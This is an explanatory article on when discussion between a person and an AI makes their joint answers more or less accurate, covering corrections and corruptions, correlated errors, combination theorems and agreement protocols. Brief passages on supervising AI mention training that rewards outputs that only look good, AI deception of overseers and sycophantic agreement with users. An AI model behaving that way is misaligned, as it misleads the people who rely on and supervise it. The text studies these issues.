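# When discussion between a human and an AI makes their joint judgment more or less accurate

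## What joint judgment is and how its accuracy is measured

A joint judgment is a single answer that draws on both a person's view of a question and an AI system's. Doctors make joint judgments when they ask a chatbot about a difficult case, and so do fact-checkers who work with an AI assistant. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety study whether such answers are more accurate than those the person or the AI would have given alone. This comparison requires questions with a correct answer that someone can eventually establish.

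One case comes from researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. A patient came to hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, improved at first and then got worse. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the medical team suspected the medication was not working. A language model (a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers in ordinary prose) suggested instead that the patient might have a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model was right, and according to TechSpot it had only the health records available at the time.

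A human can also correct an AI's mistake. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, quote an exchange in which a model's analysis wrongly described a patient as having a fever. The patient's temperature was 99.6 °F, below the 100.4 °F threshold for a fever. The physician objected that the case description mentioned no fever, and the model withdrew the claim.

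A doctor who disagrees with an AI does not know which of these two situations she is in. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reviews three policies from the medical ethics literature: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second human. The paper finds all three too schematic, partly because the doctor and the AI may both be wrong, or both partly right. The doctor could instead talk the case through with the AI. The reasons behind their two answers may show which one is mistaken, but they can also persuade whoever was right to accept the wrong answer.

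### Five forms of interaction

The accuracy of a joint judgment depends heavily on how the two views are combined. In the case of the lung-clot patient, the doctors blame the medication, while the model's output points to lupus.

In a statistical combination, the doctors and the model answer separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. The rule either averages them (if they are numbers or probabilities) or takes the answer of whichever source looks more reliable on that question. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this hybridization in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. Because there is no discussion, nobody can be talked out of a right answer, but the rule can still pick the wrong source, and it can't take anyone's reasons into account. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*,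 distinguish statistical combination from people interacting with AI output, and good results for either one are not evidence that the other works.

With one-shot advice, the model gives its answer, perhaps with an explanation or a confidence figure, and the doctors decide without being able to ask it questions. Experiments of this kind often use a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which the human is the judge and the AI is the advisor, so influence runs only from the AI to the human.

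In a cooperative conversation, each side can influence the other. The doctors can ask what in the records suggests lupus, the model can ask about an old rash, and either can revise their answer. Neither has been told which answer to defend. In one workflow that Everett and colleagues built, the doctor first writes an assessment, the model adds its own, a table shows where the two agree and differ, and then the doctor and the model can talk.

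An operator can also tell the model which answer to argue for. In this case, which is persuasion towards an assigned answer, the model makes the best case it can for lupus or for failing medication, regardless of which is true. A strong case from the model is then weaker evidence than one from an honest colleague, because the model would have argued just as hard for the other answer if told to. If a judge hears one such advocate and then decides, the protocol is called consultancy.

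In judged debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may know much less than either system, decides between them. Each system is supposed to have an incentive to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Each form still leaves open who answers first, what each side sees and how the final answer is reached. The rules for these choices make up the interaction protocol. Two experiments on "discussing a question with an AI" can differ in all three.

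### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their outputs. This works as long as raters can tell good outputs from ones that only look good. Jain and colleagues point out that when raters cannot, training rewards outputs for looking good. They call the search for a remedy "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, even ones that surpass human experts.

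In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to leaving the rating to other AI systems. An AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors, and there is a risk of deception. Their case for keeping people involved depends on people making different kinds of errors. A less accurate supervisor can still be useful if she catches some of the more accurate system's mistakes.

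A supervisor who knows less than the AI system she oversees needs help, but that help comes from AI and may pull her judgment towards the very errors she is supposed to catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) warns that human-reviewed feedback may then go on rewarding wrong or unsafe behaviour. It says that any such assistance should make errors easier to detect and should preserve human corrections. Researchers can check the second requirement by counting the corrections that remain after the assistance.

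### One hundred questions

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions separately. Both are right on 50, only the person on 10, only the AI on 25, and neither on 15. So the person scores 60 and the AI 75. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 85. Shi and colleagues take the view of a supervisor deciding whether to replace the AI's answer with the person's, so they call the 10 questions that only the person got right the opportunity and the 25 that only the AI got right the risk.

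The two then interact, and the person gives the final answer. Joint accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer is right. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the final answer is right wherever both were right and wrong wherever both were wrong, although a real discussion sometimes produces an answer that neither side had at the start. Joint accuracy then depends only on the 35 questions where exactly one of them was right.

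Suppose the person adopts the AI's answer on 20 of the 25 and on 6 of the 10. The 20 changes from a wrong answer to a right one are corrections, and the 6 changes from a right answer to a wrong one are corruptions. The last column of the table shows a second discussion, in which the person gives up only 3 of the 10 right answers.

| Answers before interaction | Questions | Right afterwards, 6 corruptions | Right afterwards, 3 corruptions |
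|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Neither right | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 77 |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as a human-AI pair doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose the AI alone scores 75 and the person alone scores below 74. A pair that scores 74 has augmentation but not synergy, while a pair that scores 77 has both. Augmentation is a sensible test where law, ethics or safety requires a human to make the decision. Otherwise, one could simply use whichever of the two is better alone, so the relevant test is synergy, which human-AI combinations usually fail to reach.

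Joint accuracy can be calculated from either party's accuracy alone. Starting from the person, it is 60 plus the corrections minus the corruptions, or 60 + 20 − 6 = 74. Starting from the AI, it is 75 plus the right answers that only the person had and kept, minus the right answers that only the AI had and the person refused, or 75 + 4 − 5 = 74. If the person had kept seven of their answers instead of four, joint accuracy would be 75 + 7 − 5 = 77. When the AI is more accurate than the person, synergy therefore requires the person to keep more right answers that only they had than they refuse right answers that only the AI had.

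In the second discussion, the pair and the AI differ in accuracy on only twelve questions, with the pair right on seven and the AI right on five. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in twelve throws about two times in five. An experiment needs far more than 100 questions to distinguish a two-point synergy from chance.

### Error correlation, calibration and independence

The two scores of 60 and 75 do not fix the ceiling at 85. That depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two judges go wrong on the same questions (or, with numerical estimates, in the same direction). Shi and colleagues measure it as excess joint error: the share of questions on which both are wrong, minus the share one would expect if their errors had nothing to do with each other. In the example this is

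0.15 − (0.40 × 0.25) = 0.05.

The positive figure means that the person and the AI are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would predict. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 10 questions, and perfect selection would get 90 right. If the person had been wrong on every question the AI got wrong, perfect selection would get 75 right, and discussion limited to choosing between the two answers could not produce synergy.

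The parties in a real discussion lack the perfect selector's knowledge and have only their reasons and confidence to go on. Confidence is useful only if it is related to being right. A judge is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that they are right on 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence. If the AI in the example put 75 per cent confidence on each of its 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help find the 25 wrong ones. Confidence can help find wrong answers only if it is lower on them than on right ones, which Shi and colleagues test separately.

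Independent error correction is one party's ability to catch the other's mistakes because it formed its own judgment without the other's influence. The AI was wrong on 25 questions, and the person, working alone, was right on 10 of those, or 40 per cent. After the first discussion, the person was right on only 4 of the 25, or 16 per cent. The person became more accurate overall but much less useful as a check on this AI. The AI can also catch the person's mistakes, since it was right on 25 of the 40 questions that the person got wrong. It can lose that ability if it sees the person's answer before producing its own and goes along with it. A tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence is called sycophancy.

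### Why results need splitting by whether the AI was right

Quite different discussions could produce the same rise from 60 to 74. There might have been 14 corrections and no corruptions, or 24 corrections and 10 corruptions, in which case the person gave up every answer on which they alone were right. A person who copies the AI on all 100 questions scores 75, so by joint accuracy alone they do better than the person who scored 74 and kept four correct answers where the AI was wrong.

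A gain also doesn't show that the person could tell good advice from bad. If they adopted the AI's answer in a random 80 per cent of disagreements, they would make 20 corrections and 8 corruptions, for a score of 72. So they could have gained 12 of the 14 points in the first discussion without any discernment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which also works with an AI that is right three times in four, makes the general point that following such an AI more often is enough to raise the number of correct decisions.

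The average also depends on which questions are asked. Suppose the person behaves as in the first discussion, adopting 80 per cent of the AI's good corrections and giving up 60 per cent of their own good answers when the AI disagrees. But now the two kinds of disagreement are reversed, so that only the person is right on 25 questions and only the AI on 10. The person scores 75 alone and 50 + 8 + 10 = 68 after the discussion, a loss of 7 points where the same behaviour previously gained 14. Experimenters usually pick the questions, and sometimes decide in advance how often the AI will be wrong, so the gain or loss they report depends partly on their own choices.

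The remedy is to report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. In the first discussion, the person's correct answers rise from 50 to 70 on the 75 questions the AI got right, and fall from 10 to 4 on the 25 it got wrong. The second figure matters more for supervision, because a supervisor is needed on the questions the AI gets wrong.

Many experiments use a similar split but count only the cases where one side was right and the other wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the share of the AI's useful corrections that people accept and the share of their own right answers that they keep against wrong advice. In the example, the person accepts 20 of 25 useful corrections (80 per cent) in both discussions, but keeps 4 of 10 right answers (40 per cent) in the first and 7 of 10 (70 per cent) in the second. Simpler measures, such as how often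 the person switches to the AI's answer, can mislead. If the 100 questions are true-or-false, the person switches in 26 of 35 disagreements in the first discussion and 23 of 35 in the second, even though the first has the worse result. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue for similar reasons that agreement with the AI is not a sufficient measure. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which is slightly wider than corruption because it includes replacing a wrong answer with the AI's different wrong answer.

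These counts require a record of what the person thought beforehand. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses the standard two-stage format, in which participants answer alone, see the language model's advice and answer again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that the person's own prediction is on record, which allows a comparison with the best possible combination of the person's and the AI's judgments. However, writing down an answer first may itself protect people from anchoring, the pull of the first answer seen on a later judgment. Findings from two-stage experiments may therefore not apply to people who open a chatbot before they have thought about the question.

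Other experiments avoid this by giving the AI to one group and not to another. They can still report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, but they measure only net changes. If right answers fall from 10 to 4, the AI could have corrupted six answers, or it could have corrupted eight while its wrong arguments prompted someone in two other cases to think further and reach the right answer.

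## What combining two judgments can achieve in theory

The accuracy of a statistical combination of a person's answer and an AI's has mathematical limits. These limits also matter for discussion, because a discussion changes the two judgments being combined.

### Averaging estimates with correlated errors

Suppose a doctor and an AI both estimate how many days a patient will spend in hospital. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero over many patients. Let h be the standard deviation of the doctor's errors (their typical size), a the standard deviation of the AI's, and r the correlation between the two. If the combined estimate puts weight w on the doctor and 1 − w on the AI, the variance of its error (the standard deviation squared) is

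w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h.

The last term is the cost of going wrong in the same direction. The weight on the doctor that makes the variance as small as possible is

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h).

Physicists use the same formula to merge measurements from different experiments (Lista, 2016, *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*). The denominator is positive unless the two errors are always identical, so the sign of the weight depends on the numerator. If the doctor is the weaker judge, her estimate gets a positive weight only if r is below a/h, the ratio of the stronger judge's standard deviation to the weaker's.

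If the standard deviation is 1 for the AI and 1.5 for the doctor, the ratio of the AI's to the doctor's is 0.67. The variance is 1 for the AI alone and 2.25 for the doctor alone.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the doctor | Variance of the best mix | Variance of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
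| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

When the human's and the AI's errors are unrelated, a plain average of their judgments improves on the AI alone by almost a fifth, even though the human is clearly the worse judge. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the plain average is worse than the AI alone, and even the best possible weighting of the two judgments is barely better than the AI alone.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) trace error correlation to shared evidence, which explains the threshold. In a simple version of their model, the AI's estimate is the average of nine equally informative facts and the doctor's is the average of four. This gives the standard deviations in the example, and the correlation is the number of shared facts divided by six. If they share three facts, the correlation is 0.5. If they share all four of her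 facts, it is 0.67, and her estimate adds nothing because the AI already has all her evidence.

In the case with three shared facts, the doctor has one fact that the AI lacks. Averaging all ten facts would give a variance of 0.90, but the best weighted average of the two finished estimates only reaches 0.96. The doctor's estimate averages her new fact with three the AI already has, and no weighting can separate it out. She would have to tell the AI the fact itself to reach 0.90.

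Finding the best weight also requires knowing the correlation. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that estimates of how forecast errors vary together can be quite unstable when the errors are highly correlated. Bates and Granger suggested in 1969 that forecasters ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by its past accuracy. In the example, this method gives the doctor a weight of 0.31 whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined judgment has a variance of 1.01, slightly worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. People who make it treat agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when both relied on the same evidence. In their model, someone who knows exactly how the two sources are related never does worse by seeing the AI's answer, but someone who neglects the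 correlation can end up less accurate than she was alone.

Above the threshold, the best weight for the doctor's estimate is negative. If the doctor's estimate is higher than the AI's, the best guess is lower than both, because the doctor tends to make the same errors as the AI, only larger. Lista warns that in this range the result depends strongly on the exact correlation, so few people could safely use a negative weight.

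### What this implies for discussion

A discussion can make the doctor more accurate and still make the combination worse. Suppose talking to the AI lowers her standard deviation from 1.5 to 1, the same as the AI's. The best mix of their estimates is then the plain average, with a variance of (1 + r)/2. If their errors were unrelated before the discussion, the best mix had a variance of 0.69, and the new average has a lower variance only if r is still below about 0.38. If she has simply adopted the AI's estimates, r is 1 and the variance is 1, so combining the two estimates is no more accurate than using the AI's alone.

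Convergence does no harm if the human and the AI settle on the best combination of their estimates, because that combination already uses what each of them knew. The joint judgment loses accuracy when their errors become more alike but the answer doesn't use the evidence behind both estimates.

Before any discussion, the correlation between human and AI errors varies a lot by subject. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The ForecastBench figure may overstate how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining judgments. Optimally recalibrating the human forecasts there cut their mean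 squared error from 0.51 to 0.15, so even without a second judge, people could have removed much of the error they shared with the models.

Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's. Only one produced a negative correlation, and only on one of the two data sets. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian moved the correlation for the survey experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. This raised the model's mean squared error from 0.029 to 0.035, but the error of its combination with the human forecasts fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The gain is tiny but consistent with the formula, which implies that a less accurate model can improve the combined forecast more if its errors are less like people's.

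Their main theoretical result applies when a person does not know how good the AI is, as is usual with a new model or a new kind of question. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's answers have at least some known minimum connection to the truth, she can move her estimate slightly towards the AI's and be sure of doing better than she would alone. If the errors are positively correlated, she has this guarantee only when the AI's minimum quality and her own uncertainty are large enough to outweigh the shared error.

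### Different kinds of case

So far the weight has been the same for every patient. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) instead divides a task into kinds of case and lets both the weight and each party's accuracy vary between them. In its main example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The records are split evenly between two kinds, and the figures are average errors in grades.

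| Kind of record | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the doctor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combination is more accurate than the algorithm alone, so this is synergy. It works because the doctor's judgment gets most of the weight where she is more accurate than the algorithm and little where she is less accurate.

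Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible if the same party is at least as good on every kind of case, or if the weight given to each party never varies. If the algorithm has the lower error everywhere, giving the doctor any weight cannot lower the error. With a constant weight of 0.25 on the doctor, the average error is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.56, and any other constant weight also gives an average between the algorithm's 0.50 and the doctor's 0.75.

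This second result doesn't apply to the hospital-stay example, where a constant weight of 0.31 beat the AI comfortably. Donahue and colleagues assume that the combined error on each kind of case lies between the errors of the two parties. That is reasonable when someone has to choose one of two diagnoses. But when two people average numbers, a guess that is too high can cancel one that is too low, so the combined error can be smaller than either person's.

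Even when neither condition holds, synergy takes more than a tendency to trust the right party. When the more accurate party is the algorithm, the requirement is

(doctor's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the doctor < covariance.

The covariance here measures how much more weight the doctor gets on cases where the algorithm does badly relative to her. In the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the improvement over the algorithm. Another of the paper's examples has the same averages and weights, but the errors differ less between kinds of case (1.00 and 0.50 for the doctor, 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm). The covariance falls to 0.10, and the combined error is 0.53, worse than the algorithm alone. With these errors, if the doctor instead gets 0.9 of the weight where she is worse than the algorithm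 and 0.1 where she is better, the combined error is 0.79, worse than either party alone.

The benefit of combining judgments depends mainly on whether the gap between doctor and algorithm changes from one kind of record to the other, and little on whether both find the same kind hard. Donahue and colleagues construct an example in which both do worse on the first kind and the combination still reaches 0.45. They also prove that a combination with synergy cannot improve on the unaided doctor for every kind of case. In the table, her error on the second kind rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

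### The No Free Lunch theorem

The doctor in that example needs to know which kind of case she is looking at and who is better at it, but often she has only the two parties' confidence to go by. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that confidence is not enough, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which two calibrated parties each state a probability that the answer is yes. A fixed rule assigns a yes or a no to each pair of probabilities. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible set of cases, it is right at least as often as the *less* accurate party, which is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They prove that the only reliable rules are those that always follow the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

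A set of 34 cases shows what can go wrong.

| Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Cases | True answer | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 27 | Yes | 90% |
| 90% | 25% | 3 | No | 57.5% |
| 25% | 90% | 3 | No | 57.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 1 | Yes | 25% |

A person and an AI judge the same 34 yes-or-no cases. Each says 90 per cent on 30 cases, of which 27 are yes, and 25 per cent on the other four, of which one is yes. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, and each alone gets 30 cases right. They disagree on six cases, and the answer to all six is no. Averaging their probabilities gives yes on those six. It also gives no on the one case where both say 25 per cent and the answer is yes, so it gets only 27 right. Following whoever is more confident does equally badly. A judgment of 90 per cent is right nine times in ten overall, but here it is always wrong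 when the other party says 25 per cent. Calibration describes each party on its own, not how reliable one is *given what the other has said*.

A rule that followed whichever of the two gave the lower probability would do very well on these cases, unlike averaging. But the proof shows how to build a set of cases on which a rule does badly, for any rule that sometimes goes against the person and sometimes against the AI. Averaging, for example, goes against the AI when the person says 90 per cent and the AI says 25, because it answers yes.

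1. Start with three cases in which they say this and the true answer is no. Averaging gets all three wrong.
2. Add 27 cases whose answer is yes and which the person cannot tell apart from the first three. Her 90 per cent is now calibrated. The AI recognises the 27 and is certain of the answer.
3. Add one more yes case, which the AI cannot tell apart from the first three and of which the person is certain. The AI's 25 per cent is now calibrated too.

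Of these 31 cases, the person gets 28 right, the AI gets 30, and averaging gets 28. Averaging overrules the AI here and is less accurate than it. In a second set with the roles swapped, averaging is less accurate than the person. Over the 62 cases together, the person and the AI each get 58 right, and averaging gets 56. Peng and colleagues show that a similar set of cases can be constructed for any rule that contradicts each party somewhere, whatever the probabilities involved.

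The theorem shows that every such rule has a bad set of cases. It doesn't establish how common such sets are, so averaging may still work well on most real tasks, but calibration alone isn't enough to know that it will.

### Overruling only obvious errors

The exception for certainty leaves one safe way of working together, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrules it only when certain. If a calibrated party is 100 per cent sure of an answer, that answer is always right, so overruling can correct errors but not introduce them. The physician who told a model that its patient did not have a fever came close to this, since anyone can check a temperature against a threshold.

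High confidence is not enough because, as Peng and colleagues point out, a prediction of 95 per cent may be far from calibrated on exactly those cases where the other party disagrees. The strategy therefore removes only blunders and leaves the difficult disagreements to whoever is in charge. It also depends on people and AI systems being certain only when they are right, which neither can guarantee.

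### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when answers are scored as right or wrong. If the score is instead the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, the average of two probabilities never does worse than the worse of the two. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two possible answers.

It also doesn't cover rules that use chance. Tossing a coin to decide whom to follow gives an expected accuracy halfway between the two parties, which meets the standard of reliability but never beats the better one. A related result in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) suggests that chance would not help much more than this. The paper considers a decision-maker who knows how good each source is on its own, but not how the sources are correlated, and wants the best guaranteed result. With two possible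 states of the world and two possible actions, she can do no better than use the best single source, even if she may randomise. With more actions, she can do better by using different sources for different choices. In the paper's example, a health agency decides whether to give a Covid treatment and whether to give a flu treatment. Basing both choices on the same symptom guarantees 15 points, while basing the Covid treatment on coughs and the flu treatment on fevers guarantees 17.

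Knowing how the two parties' answers relate to the correct answer removes the obstacle. Someone who had seen enough earlier cases like the 34 in the table would get all 34 right by answering yes when the two parties agree and no when they disagree. Learning this pattern requires a record of both parties' answers and the correct ones. Designers of statistical combinations use such a record when they test their rules.

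Finally, the rule in the theorem uses only the two probabilities, not the reasons behind them. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) gives an extreme example of how much information this can lose. Two experts each forecast 50 per cent every time, although their combined information determines the answer. This would happen if, for example, a doctor and an AI each held one test result, and the patient had the disease exactly when the two results matched. No rule can recover the answer from two forecasts of 50 per cent. Repeatedly exchanging forecasts, as in the theorems on conversation until agreement, would not help either, because neither forecast would change. If the doctor told the AI her test result, the AI would know the answer.

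## What exchanging estimates can achieve in theory

A fixed rule combines two estimates once. In a conversation, the doctor and the AI can also revise their estimates after hearing each other's. Economists and computer scientists have studied the results of such revisions. In most of their theorems, the two sides take turns stating a probability without giving reasons.

### Agreement between ideal reasoners

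The earliest theorems assume ideal Bayesian reasoners. Such a reasoner starts with a prior (the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence) and updates it by the laws of probability to a posterior. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

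*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) described how people could reach agreement by taking turns stating their posterior probabilities. For example, suppose patients come in six equally common types, and only types 3 and 4 have a certain disease. The doctor's examination shows whether a patient is in types 1 to 3 or types 4 to 6. The AI's records show whether the patient is in types 1 to 4 or types 5 and 6. The doctor and the AI both know all this, but neither knows that this patient is type 1.

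1. The doctor says one third. She would say this about any patient, because one type in each of her groups has the disease, so the AI learns nothing.
2. The AI says one half, because two of its four remaining types have the disease.
3. The doctor says one third again. If her patient had been one of types 4 to 6, the AI's answer would have told her it was type 4, and she would have said 100 per cent. The AI can now rule out type 4.
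4. The AI says one third.

The doctor never changed her estimate, but when she repeated it, the AI changed its own. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any n, there is a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Each side can learn from a repetition only if it knows what the other would have said given different evidence.

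Aaronson (2005) found in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two ideal reasoners can agree to within ε, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. They don't need to state exact numbers. In one of Aaronson's protocols, each side reports only whether its estimate is well below, close to or well above that of an imagined observer who has heard the conversation so far but has no other evidence.

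### Agreement without accuracy

Two sides can agree and still be inaccurate, like the doctor and the AI who each held one test result and both said 50 per cent. In the usual version of that example, each side holds one bit, a 0 or a 1 set by a fair coin, and the answer is the sum of the bits modulo 2: yes if they differ and no if they match. The two agree at once, with an average squared error of 0.25. (Psychologists give human groups tasks of a similar kind, called hidden profiles.)

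Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such failures have probability zero. A small change to the example shows why. If the AI's bit is 1 in 50.1 per cent of cases, a doctor who holds a 0 puts 50.1 per cent on yes, and a doctor who holds a 1 puts 49.9 per cent. Her estimate now reveals her bit, so the AI knows the answer. But if she rounds to the nearest whole per cent, she reports 50 per cent in both cases and the AI learns nothing. The result therefore offers little assurance when people state probabilities in round numbers.

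Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, looked for a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. They measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it lowers the expected squared error. The doctor's and the AI's evidence are substitutes if

value of the doctor's evidence to someone who has the AI's ≤ its value to someone who does not.

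This condition must hold at the start and after any exchange that narrows down what each side may have seen. Three cases illustrate it.

| What the doctor and the AI know | Value of the doctor's evidence alone | Its value to someone with the AI's evidence | Substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the same test result | Whatever the test is worth | 0 | Yes |
| One bit each, and the quantity to estimate is the average of the bits | 1/16 | 1/16 | Yes |
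| One bit each, and the answer is the sum modulo 2 | 0 | 1/4 | No |

If the condition holds, any conversation that brings the two sides close to agreement also brings them close to the estimate they would make if they pooled all their evidence, however little they have told each other. Frongillo and colleagues also proved versions of this result for other measures of distance. Squared distance is a poor measure of agreement about a catastrophe because it treats probabilities of one in a hundred and one in ten billion as almost the same.

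The condition excludes facts that are more informative together than separately, and medicine has many such facts. Two drugs can each be safe alone and dangerous in combination. If the doctor knows about one and the AI about the other, they may quickly agree that the risk is low. Experiments on human-AI partnerships address how often people and models hold complementary knowledge of this kind.

### Calibration instead of ideal reasoning

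The assumption that both sides share a correct prior doesn't hold for a real doctor and an AI, and the assumption of exact Bayesian updating often requires too much computation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a condition that each side's track record must meet. The protocol runs over many days.

1. A new case arrives. The AI sees some facts about it and the doctor sees others.
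2. The AI states an estimate of the outcome between 0 and 1.
3. The doctor replies with her own estimate, the AI replies with a revised one, and they continue in turn.
4. They stop when two successive estimates are within ε of each other.
5. Both learn the true outcome, and the next day begins.

The condition is called conversation calibration. For the AI, it requires that for every round k in which the AI speaks, and for every pair of values v and v′,

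Σ 1[the AI says v in round k] · 1[the doctor said v′ in round k − 1] · (v − yₜ) = 0.

The sum runs over all days t on which the conversation reaches round k, and yₜ is that day's outcome. Each 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So of all the days on which the AI answered the doctor's 40 per cent with 70 per cent, the outcome must have been yes on 70 per cent. The doctor must meet the same condition in her rounds.

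Conversation calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. In the 34 cases that illustrated the No Free Lunch theorem, both parties were calibrated, but a judgment of 90 per cent was always wrong when the other party said 25 per cent. A party with conversation calibration could not keep saying 90 per cent when the other said 25.

Conversation calibration guarantees that every substantial revision reduces error. Take 100 cases in which the doctor says 40 per cent and the AI answers 70, so that 70 of the outcomes are yes. The average squared errors are

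doctor: 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30

AI: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the difference between 0.4 and 0.7. In general, a calibrated revision from v′ to v lowers the average squared error by (v − v′)².

The limit on the number of rounds follows from this. A conversation continues only while the two estimates are at least ε apart, so each round lowers the squared error on that case by at least ε² on average. While more than a share δ of cases remain unsettled, the average squared error over all cases falls by at least ε²δ per round. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. With ε = δ = 0.1, the doctor and the AI will be within ten percentage points of each other on 90 per cent of cases after at most 1,000 rounds.

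That figure is a loose worst-case bound. A calibrated party starts with an average squared error of at most 0.25, so the same argument gives about 250 rounds. Collina, Goel and colleagues obtain a bound of 1/(εδ) when the two sides name only the action they think best, such as a treatment. Here ε is the largest loss that either side expects from following the other's choice. This bound gives 100 rounds, which is still far more than a doctor has time for.

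The guarantee also concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out corruption. Suppose that in the 100 cases above, the doctor adopts the AI's estimate of 70 per cent and therefore changes her answer from no to yes. She corrects 70 wrong answers and corrupts 30 right ones, even though this is the right policy given the two estimates.

### When predictions alone match pooled information

The two-bit example satisfies conversation calibration. Both sides say 50 per cent, the answer is yes half the time, and they agree immediately. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition under which exchanging predictions does better than this.

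The weak-learning condition concerns three classes of models: those that use only the doctor's facts, those that use only the AI's, and those that use both. It requires that, on every possible set of cases where some model using both beats the best constant guess, some model using only the doctor's facts or only the AI's also beats it, though possibly by much less.

To see why this is enough, suppose the doctor and the AI have settled on 30 per cent for some group of cases, and a model with both sets of facts could still do better there. By the weak-learning condition, the doctor or the AI could then do at least slightly better with their own facts alone. But the protocol requires each side to have already made the best use of its own facts for every combination of what it has just said and heard, so no such improvement can be left. The final predictions are therefore as accurate as the best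 model in the pooled class, up to an error that shrinks with experience and longer conversations, even though neither side has seen the other's facts.

If the pooled class includes the rule "yes if the bits differ", the two-bit example violates the condition, because that rule is always right but no prediction from one bit alone is better than a constant 50 per cent. Linear models, which add up weighted facts, satisfy the condition as long as the weights are bounded. The guarantee for linear models holds for any data, but it can be met without any improvement over a constant guess. In the two-bit example, the best linear model of both bits answers 50 per cent every time, so a conversation that ends at 50 per cent has matched it.

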